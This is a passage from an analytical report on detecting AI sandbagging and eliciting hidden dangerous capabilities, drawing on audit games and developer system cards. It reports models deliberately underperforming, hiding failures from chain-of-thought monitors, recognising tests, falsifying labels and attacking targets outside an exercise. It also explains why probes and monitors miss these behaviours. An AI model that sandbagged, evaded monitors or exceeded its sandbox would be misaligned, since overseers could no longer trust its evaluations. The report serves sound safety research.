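| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly without training and two with it. At the end of the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probabilities it gave were probably more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules rewarded probabilities above 90%. Its one success without training, Oak, was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak on the reasoning puzzles (92%), where the red team had not meant Oak to sandbag, and less suspicious of it on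 hacking (75%).

Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right in 19% of games and at most two right in half of them. The totals are therefore poor evidence that the methods were worse than guessing, and the reasons for the mistakes are more informative.

In the first phase, the blue team mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science questions as possibly calibrated to avoid suspicion. Yew repeated commands that had already failed. This looked suspicious in such a large model, but Yew was the trusted reference model in disguise. The sixteen special prompts included a prayer, instructions to underperform and a request to act as the mathematician John von Neumann. Some harmless models improved with prompts unrelated to the task, while Cedar improved less than Yew did. Maple's success rate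 rose from 5% to 48% when the blue team showed it a winning game of tic-tac-toe, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging.

The best evidence in that phase came from probes that the blue team trained to distinguish a model's activations when it plays an honest character from those when it plays a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probe for Oak did not work at all. The team was unsure what the probes were measuring and gave them little weight.

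The blue team had done better in the trial game. It rated none of the three harmless models, which were unmodified, more than 30% likely to be sandbagging. It gave 91% to a sandbagger trained on answers written under instructions to do badly, because that model made obviously deliberate mistakes, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. It gave only 49% to a second sandbagger, which was trained on weaker models' answers. Transcripts may therefore be enough to catch a sandbagger that makes obviously deliberate mistakes, but may not be enough to catch one trained to fail as a weaker model would.

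### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team looked for a question that Claude Opus consistently answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. It then fine-tuned the suspect model on a single successful transcript, repeated up to 64 times, and kept the saved version that scored highest on the whole task. It used one demonstration instead of sixteen because it expected this to unlock a sandbagging model while improving harmless models less.

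The table gives the percentage of each task that a model completed correctly.

| Model and task | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, puzzles | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar, hacking | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Cedar, science | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 100 | 96 |
| Oak, hacking | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab, science | 55 | 65 | – |
| Maple, science | 49 | 54 | – |
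| Yew, science | 26 | 35 | – |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5 | 59 | – |

Wherever a model was sandbagging, training on one demonstration raised its score above its score with the password. Under the recovery formula used for locked models, Cedar's recovery on hacking is (59 − 31) / (58 − 31) = 28/27, or about 1.04. Oak's is (64 − 28) / (41 − 28) = 36/13, or about 2.8, which is far enough above 1 to mean that the training did more than remove the lock.

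The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score is a better ceiling here than Oak's score with the password, because the red team's training had also made Oak worse at hacking in general. After training on one hacking demonstration, the original model rose from 57% to 63%, about where Oak ended up. In all five cases of sandbagging in the table, the retrained sandbagger finished within four points of the original model after the same training, which is good evidence that little or no ability remained hidden.

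Keeping the best saved version requires an answer key, and it exaggerates the gains a little. On a 200-question test that a model gets half right, the best score from six independent runs would typically be 4 to 5 points too high. Some of the smaller rises in harmless models may be entirely due to this exaggeration.

The blue team saw only some of these results during the game. It ran out of time before it could train any model on hacking or tic-tac-toe demonstrations, and it did not train Yew at all. It trained Oak on puzzles and code, saw no improvement on hacking, and lowered its probability from 93% to 49%, so access to training made its verdict on Oak worse. Taylor and colleagues, who already knew the answers, think that Oak's 36-point rise would have convinced the team and that training would probably have made it less suspicious of Yew.

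### Why removal was easier than detection

On the science questions, Cedar rose by 17 points after one demonstration. The password alone raised its score by only 8 points, from 37 to 45, so about 9 points of the gain were unrelated to the lock. Yew also rose by 9 points and Baobab by 10, though neither had any hidden ability. Unlocking Cedar therefore added less to its score than ordinary improvement added to Baobab's. A tester who saw an unfamiliar model rise by 10 points could not tell whether the demonstration had revealed a hidden ability or improved the model in the ordinary way.

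If the blue team had flagged every rise of at least 15 points outside tic-tac-toe, it would have caught Cedar and Oak without flagging any harmless model. But a cutoff is easy to pick after seeing the answers, and this one would miss a sandbagger that hid 8 points and gained little else. The cutoff has to exclude tic-tac-toe because Baobab rose by 70 points there. The opponent in that game always responds to the same moves in the same way, so a model can win by replaying the demonstration.

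A tester who needs only an accurate score can mostly ignore whether it rose because the model had been hiding something. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on the science questions. Cedar would get them only after the extra training, which raised its score from 37% to 54%. Baobab would get them with or without the training, and Yew would not get them either way. The tester does have to make sure that a model can't solve the rest of the test by copying the demonstration, or the score will be too high, as it was in tic-tac-toe.

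Some testers need to know whether a model was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that sandbagging could point to other deceptive behaviour. A developer who learned that a model had concealed its hacking ability would have reason to doubt its behaviour on other tasks, including those for which no one has written a demonstration. Taylor and colleagues add that developers need evidence of sandbagging to coordinate a response, and to check that their elicitation is working. A higher score after training does not by itself show that a model was sandbagging. If sandbagging is much rarer among real models than the two in five of this game, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would mostly flag models that were not sandbagging.

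Oak's puzzle results show how similar the two cases can be. Oak scored 80% with or without the password, compared with 88% for the original model, and one demonstration raised Oak's score to 87%. The blue team was right that Oak could do better, but its accusation was false under the rules because the red team had caused the shortfall by accident.

Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, concede that a password lock has the same structure as harmless under-elicitation, since in both cases a change of circumstances improves the model's performance. They think they should either have trained the harmless models to their full ability before the game or required the sandbagging models to represent themselves as underperforming on purpose. Fully training the harmless models would have made the blue team's job easier, but testers of real models can't count on such training.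 The failure to detect sandbagging may thus be partly due to how the game's models were built, though sandbagging would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary under-elicitation in a real audit.

After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the weights, which had looked promising for detecting sandbagging in models instructed to underperform. In those models, the best noisy run had typically scored about twice as high as the model without noise. In Cedar and Oak, the gain averaged 9% of the original score on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% where they performed well. The gain correlated with how far a model fell short of the original Llama model (0.74), and the relation was similar with and without the password. Adding noise can therefore reveal that a model is underperforming without identifying the cause.

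After the game, the researchers tried two other methods, which were also inconclusive. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret, found features related to errors and hedging in both sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the original Llama model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model never openly refused. A suspicious auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging.

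### Training on other tasks

Demonstrations of the wrong task worked only on Cedar. A single science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. In tests after the game, demonstrations of every task except tic-tac-toe improved Cedar on other tasks. Oak barely improved. A puzzle demonstration raised its puzzle score by 7 points and did not improve its hacking.

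Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking a model in one subject usually unlocked it in others too. But their models were also underperforming in the subject used for training, so there was underperformance for the training to correct. Oak was not sandbagging on puzzles or code, so there was no reason for training on them to change its behaviour on hacking. Training a model on harmless microbiology may therefore remove sandbagging that covers the whole field, but not sandbagging limited to the hazardous part.

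Oak is an extreme case, however. Its behaviour depends on how the prompt lists the tools, and the puzzles and code completion used no tools. A demonstration of a harmless command-line task would have been a closer match and might have worked better.

Improvement that spreads from one task to another isn't a sign of sandbagging either. One programming demonstration raised the harmless reference model's puzzle score by 10 points, the same gain as from a puzzle demonstration.

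Anti-refusal training did not help with any model. The blue team trained the models on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models almost stopped refusing, but their scores on most tasks fell. Hofstätter and colleagues had recommended this method for testers who have no good demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used anti-refusal data much closer to the test, which makes success more likely. If this explains the different results, anti-refusal training is a poor substitute for demonstrations when testers have nothing that resembles the task.

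### How far the result extends

The evidence that one-demonstration training works comes from a small sample. The two games used ten organisms. Four were sandbagging, and all four came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table above contains five combinations of model and task with sandbagging, and the training succeeded in all five. Even if these cases were independent, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of only 55%. The cases are not independent, because four of them involve Cedar.

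The final game also had only one blue team, which could not repeat the game once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no detection rates. A team with more time, or one that trained the models before the transcripts had misled it, might have done much better.

Like password-locked models, Cedar and Oak may not behave like real sandbaggers. Taylor and Bloom think a real sandbagger might resist retraining in ways that these two did not, but might also reveal its sandbagging by reasoning about when to fail. The red team had been preparing another model organism, Willow, by training it on answers written under instructions to underperform and then using RL to remove the obvious signs of sandbagging. Willow probably has a clearer notion of itself as sandbagging, but it was not ready in time for the game.

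All five tasks had clear right answers, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an ideal demonstration for open-ended work such as research. They also warn that fine-tuning on another model's transcript could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks. The AI Security Institute points out that developers do not always let outside testers train the model at all.

A single correct demonstration is partial supervision, not weak supervision. The blue team got its demonstrations from a model stronger than any of the suspects. Testers of the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use, so they would need an expert to write the demonstration, which is feasible for a hacking challenge that the expert can solve. The audit did not test what happens when nobody can write a correct demonstration, and the blue team did not train on a weaker model's answers or use RL. The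 closest evidence for that case is still an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which much of the hidden ability often stayed hidden after they trained locked models on a weaker model's answers.

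## Elicitation in tests of released models

After the audit game, the organisers could tell the blue team what each model had been hiding, but a developer has to decide whether to release a new model without ever getting that answer. In 2024 Anthropic tried to bring out a new model's dangerous abilities by training it on a weaker model's answers. OpenAI's later tests relied on other methods.

### Claude 3 and its weaker teacher

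Anthropic tested Claude 3 with the help of demonstrations from an earlier Claude and concluded that Claude 3 did not need the stricter safeguards of the next level in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to risk. Greenblatt and colleagues think the evidence was weaker than it looked, because their own locked models often performed far below their full ability after similar training.

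Suppose the earlier Claude could do 20% of some set of hazardous tasks, and Anthropic would have added safeguards at 50%. If Claude 3 scored 30% after training, it would have passed. But with a PGR of 0.25, its ceiling would have been 60%, since (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. Burns and colleagues almost never got a PGR above 0.2 on reward modelling, so 0.25 is not a pessimistic assumption. A low score would have been more convincing if Claude 3 had failed to keep up with its teacher, but that was unlikely for a newer and generally more capable model. Anthropic may still have been right about Claude 3, but if it was wrong, it could not have learned much from this kind of test.

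### OpenAI's worst case for an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect training data about the hazard and can spend over a million dollars on computing, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch.

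They first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. In the audit, by contrast, fine-tuning on examples of compliance had lowered most scores.

For biology, they continued the RL with a web browser and a mixture of public and in-house question sets. Their first experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. To create training data for this, they had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, put errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. This gets around the shortage of good answers, because the location of a planted error is known even if nobody could have found it unaided.

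The effect depended on the test. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the published model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On a test of protocol errors, the retrained model still scored below the experts despite the special training data. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. Asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

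Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The published model never refused the hacking tests, and the model trained with a browser made no attempt to use it in 74% of attempts. The researchers had blocked every site they could find that gave away solutions. They trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, mostly of school or university level, and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model ran out of time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working.

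The researchers also tried SFT with a teacher stronger than the student. They had an in-house precursor of o3 attempt the easier challenges, then trained gpt-oss on its successful solutions. The score did not improve, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions to resemble its own writing. This result is more informative than the Claude 3 test because the demonstrations were better. It isn't conclusive, because the solutions covered easier problems than the test did, and training on another model's transcripts can disrupt a reasoning model.

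More attempts would have raised the score. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after the extra training. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3.

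That comparison holds even if OpenAI under-elicited o3. If o3's measured scores were too low to count as High, then so were the lower scores of gpt-oss, whatever o3 could really do. But the comparison does require that the researchers elicited nearly all of gpt-oss's capability. They acknowledge several reasons why they may not have: their training data were limited and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. A similar OpenAI model that had seen about twice as much biology did no better on the biology tests, which offers some reassurance on the last point.

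OpenAI's other argument for release was that some open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those rival models, so they probably underestimated the rivals' capabilities. This under-elicitation would have made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, which is an error on the side of caution.

All of this training aimed to estimate the most a malicious person could do with the model. It would have protected less against exploration hacking, although the demonstrations from o3's precursor would have helped somewhat in cybersecurity. The researchers did not use a weaker model as the teacher in either field.

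### Closed models: removing refusals

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing the weights. Astra is its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High, and it counts as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the elicitation for the hazard tests as scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", and calls the results a lower bound that fine-tuning or longer runs might exceed. Its account of those tests does not mention fine-tuning on the hazardous tasks, either with a few correct demonstrations or with a weaker model's answers.

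It describes at length how refusals are corrected for. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. The table gives Astra's scores in percent, alongside the level of expert performance that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

| Test | Score as measured | Refusals counted as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
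| Errors in published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

On the tacit knowledge test, correcting for refusals is enough by itself to move Astra across the warning level. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 54. That assumption is generous, but Astra also crosses the warning level under a milder one. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, its score would be 38/44, or about 86%.

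This correction deals only with open refusals. If a model deliberately chooses a wrong answer, the answer counts as wrong, just as it would for a model that didn't know.

The Critical level in biology concerns helping experts create new threats. Astra's safety training makes it refuse much of this work, so OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. In four tests, the model had to predict unpublished experimental results, such as how well bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from various mammals. Astra stayed below the provisional warning level on all four. On the coronavirus test, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a warning level of 0.75. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Refusals therefore do not explain these low scores.

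Laboratory measurements also let graders who know less than the model score its answers, because they can check them against the experimental results. OpenAI could in principle have used some of those measurements for on-distribution training. One task, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, comes with 5,000 labelled sequences, but training on that many could teach the model the task.

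Astra's score of zero on one protein-binding test is hard to interpret, because inability, confusion about the task and deliberate failure would all produce it. In the test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to say which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. Astra's helpful-only version also scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.6%. OpenAI dropped the test partly because some unfinished versions of the model worked out from the name of a variable that exactly one protein was right. That could inflate a score, but it does not explain the zero.

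In cybersecurity, the question of an upper bound mattered less because Astra succeeded. OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser and a widely used operating-system kernel. They gave it the source code, web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents, but contributed no ideas of their own. Astra broke into the browser within 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. It gained full control of the kernel in under 12 hours.

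Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve 86 of 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, so better elicitation may not explain why their results differed. Still, someone with only Irregular's results would have thought Astra less dangerous than OpenAI found it to be.

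Outside testers had less time and access than the developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. SecureBio received a helpful-only version and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's safety filters switched off. AISI could not finish its planned tests of how well monitors would catch Astra in longer tasks. OpenAI does not report that any of them fine-tuned the model.

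Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, and reported in July 2026 that it was still far from being able to run an influence campaign on its own, while the released model refused to try. Like the anti-refusal training in the audit, using a helpful-only version would probably not remove sandbagging limited to a few tasks.

### How much a different set-up can add

How testers run a model can greatly change its score, even without training. A striking recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, although it is not a hazard test. It is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's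 standard harness and 99.9% with another. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because the standard harness is the same for every developer. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% with a different harness. The higher figure would be the relevant one for a hazard test, since an attacker has no reason to use the worse harness. A tester with only the standard harness would have missed 37 percentage points, even though nobody had trained Astra to hide anything.

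Cyber tests have produced similar revisions. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) includes tasks in which a model has to exploit errors in how a program handles memory. The best scores were 0.05 out of 1 for buffer overflows and 0.24 for a more advanced group of errors. A few months later, Google's security researchers reported scores of 1.00 and 0.76 in *Project Naptime* (2024), after letting the models reason at length, try several times, and use a debugger and other standard security tools.

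In 2024, Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% on InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level hacking challenges, in a dangerous capability evaluation. Palisade Research reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) by using prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Part of the difference comes from newer models, so it overstates the effect of elicitation. But Palisade's methods were all ordinary, and any attacker could have used them.

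Such gains didn't appear when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Letting the model choose the best of several next steps added little to its hacking score, and no alternative to RL added more than four points. The large gains came in tests where the first testers had left out something the model needed, such as a debugger or a way of managing a long history. OpenAI, by contrast, had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and had given it a terminal. A tester can't know in advance whether the model lacks something it needs, so a failed attempt to raise the score is more reassuring the more thorough it was.

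### Do models hold back without being told to?

In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge but answer everything else normally. The models could do this, and could also aim for a particular score. These results show that a model can sandbag selectively, which any model sandbagging deliberately would need to be able to do.

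By 2026 models had become much better at concealing sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then checked Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of sandbagging. When Astra had instructions to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

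A monitor that catches one question in ten may still be useful. The fall in accuracy corresponds to about 64 of the 400 questions, so a rate of 11% would give around seven alarms. How informative those alarms are depends on how many the monitor raises for an honest model. OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which caught almost nothing on WMDP. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

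Part of the reason is that Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model can solve without written reasoning, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. The result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Choosing a wrong option on a multiple-choice question takes far less thought than solving such problems.

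All of these models underperformed because someone told them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. A model that fails a test on request is following an instruction, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it would fail without one. This criticism applies to van der Weij and colleagues' experiments and to OpenAI's. The experiments are still relevant because they show how far a tester could rely on detection if a model did have a motive to underperform, which in Astra's case is not far.

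Experiments that don't ask models to fail provide better evidence about motive. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), models took an arithmetic test after finding a document that said a high score would lead the developers to remove the models' mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers had also given most models a goal that losing this ability would frustrate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even without one. The critics can reply that the researchers planted the document and that the model may have taken it as a hint about what the developers wanted. Even then, the score understated the model's accuracy by 65 points, and a tester who didn't know about the document couldn't have explained the drop.

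Apollo found something comparable in its tests for the Astra card, in which models had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The models did bad work deliberately and without being told to, although falsifying data is different from failing a capability test. AISI looked for a related behaviour in Astra, sabotage of safety research, and found no instances. These results, together with the reasoning about holding back that Jang and colleagues observed in frontier models, make unprompted sandbagging plausible. They don't include a case in which a released model hid a hazardous ability in a real evaluation.

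To hide an ability during a test, a model also has to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary programming work, which were meant to look real, Astra mentioned being evaluated 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%. These figures count only what the models wrote, so the models could have recognised tests more often.

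Recognising a test might also raise a model's score, because the model might try harder or do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and it often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. In such a case, awareness of the test could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

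Anthropic has checked its dangerous capability evaluations for sandbagging, using a procedure quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of that model's system card. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, covering two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low helpfulness, or signs that the model had considered any of these. A sample of this size would probably include examples of frequent sandbagging, but if the model held back in only one transcript in a thousand, there would be a 37% chance that the sample contained no example.

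This is a kind of weak supervision in which an older, smaller model grades a newer one, but it is meant to detect sandbagging rather than remove it. It works only if the model reveals that it is sandbagging. As thezvi reads Anthropic's position, a sandbagging model would not always mention the sandbagging but would probably mention it at least once. That assumption was reasonable for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, but OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that testers can't rely on it for every later model. On-distribution training works even if the model never reveals its sandbagging, so it has become more attractive as monitoring has become less reliable.

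### What rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging, during tests. It lists fine-tuning among the possible methods, along with prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing time. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools its ordinary users will have.

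OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) similarly calls for testers to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker could achieve. How far they go depends on the access that attackers will have, and the framework gives fine-tuning as the appropriate step for a model whose weights OpenAI will publish. This explains the difference between the two OpenAI cases. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before attackers could do so themselves. Attackers would have to steal Astra to retrain it, and OpenAI has encrypted its stored copies and restricted access to them.

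Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024), testers were to assume that someone might steal the weights, test models without their safety training, and consider what a realistic attacker could gain through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, the policy required basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anthropic replaced this version with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

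These company standards are based on what an attacker could do, so in Redwood Research's terms they are rules for human-bounding elicitation. They don't settle how to bound the capabilities of a model that might hold back on its own. For that purpose, whether outsiders can fine-tune the model doesn't matter, because the developer always can. The developer would have as much reason to fine-tune Astra on examples of a hazardous task as it had with gpt-oss.

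The EU code covers this case because it requires methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, but it leaves developers to work out what the state of the art demands. The AISI audit and OpenAI's results on covert sandbagging make it harder for a developer to argue that a helpful-only model and a monitor are enough for tasks where somebody can write a correct demonstration. If nobody can write one, the code gives no guidance on whether a weaker model's answers are an acceptable substitute.

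## How much elicitation research adds to general capabilities

Some methods that help testers bring out a dangerous ability could also help developers build better products. Elicitation research adds to general capabilities most directly when a developer uses one of its methods to train chatbots or coding assistants. Developers sometimes publish such attempts, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

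Elicitation research can also help people who want to misuse a model. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can use a published method for removing refusals or for training effectively on a few demonstrations. An attacker may want only one ability from an existing model.

A result can be useful to competitors even if the method stays secret. AISI found that a model could do four-hour hacking tasks, instead of 40-minute ones, when given 20 times as many tokens. Anyone who builds AI agents could take that as a hint to use more tokens. This influence is hard to document because companies have little reason to announce that a paper changed their plans. Developers also publish their own successes, so it is seldom clear how much a tester's report added.

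### What the studies borrowed and gave back

Most of the training methods in elicitation studies came from research on improving models in general. Greenblatt and colleagues say the RL methods they used on password-locked models are common for fine-tuning language models. They took expert iteration from papers published in 2017 and 2023, and DPO and its iterated version from recent work on training models with preferences. They also tried PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, but struggled to get it to work. Developers who rely on RL for their main products probably had little to learn about technique from this study.

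The theory also draws on earlier work. Lang and colleagues used an expansion condition to explain weak-to-strong gains. According to Qiu and colleagues, this condition adapts an assumption that other researchers introduced in 2021 to analyse self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a self-labelling method, searches for labels with a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, an optimisation technique much older than language models.

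The studies were mostly useful to other testers. Greenblatt and colleagues published their code, and later groups used password-locked models to compare prompting, noise and grafting. Unlocking such a model doesn't improve anyone's product, because it only restores an ability that the researchers had hidden.

Methods that work without good labels are the main exception. Qiu and colleagues treat ICM, bootstrapping and debate, in which models argue for competing answers, as closely related forms of self-improvement. They note that some of these methods were developed to supervise very capable models but are also meant to raise a model's capabilities using its own supervision while preserving its safety. Gains in general capabilities are therefore an intended result of some of this research.

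Even here, elicitation research wasn't the only source of the idea. Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, mention several studies from the same period that trained models without labels by making them more certain of their answers. Those studies focused on mathematics and code, and on one family of models. Even without ICM, developers would probably have learned that label-free training can work. Wen and colleagues' distinctive claim is that such training can match human supervision on a wider range of tasks, including training a general assistant.

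### Attempts to use the methods in production

That assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, is the clearest case of an elicitation method tried as general training. It and its human-supervised counterpart both went through 250,000 episodes of RL on a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction following, and they performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on two groups of chat questions. A method like this can save a developer time and labelling costs even if the final product is no better.

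How much the experiment shows about spillover depends partly on the judge, which was another reward model rather than a group of users. Wen and colleagues suspect that the assistant fell behind at mathematics and code because Anthropic's human labels are better for such clear-cut reasoning tasks. They expect people to remain involved in practice, for example by writing the principles an assistant should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended. They present the assistant as an experiment, not as a released Anthropic product.

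Anthropic was less successful in 2026 when it tried one of the AI agents' weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, where the method brought no clear gain. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the agents' work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. The agents' work cost about $18,000, and the code and datasets are public, so other developers can try the methods cheaply.

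The two published accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The method described in the post estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. If the technical post is right, the best method might still work in production. However, both accounts warn that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were given, so more failures of this kind are likely.

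Training on weak supervision can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmarks after different kinds of weak-to-strong training. Plain fine-tuning on a weak model's outputs lowered the reported scores by about 2.5 to 5.6 points. A developer would have to weigh such losses against any gains from the training.

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a follow-up in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They could outperform ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one.

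Anthropic describes the follow-up as building on the weak-to-strong experiment. It reused the approach of having agents try out ideas and receive a score. Someone could have similar agents work on a capability benchmark, and this may matter more for general capabilities than any of the weak-to-strong methods the agents found. It is uncertain how much the experiments add, though, since AI models already help to develop their successors.

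### How much a method can add after initial training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on better data. Testers use the same kinds of technique.

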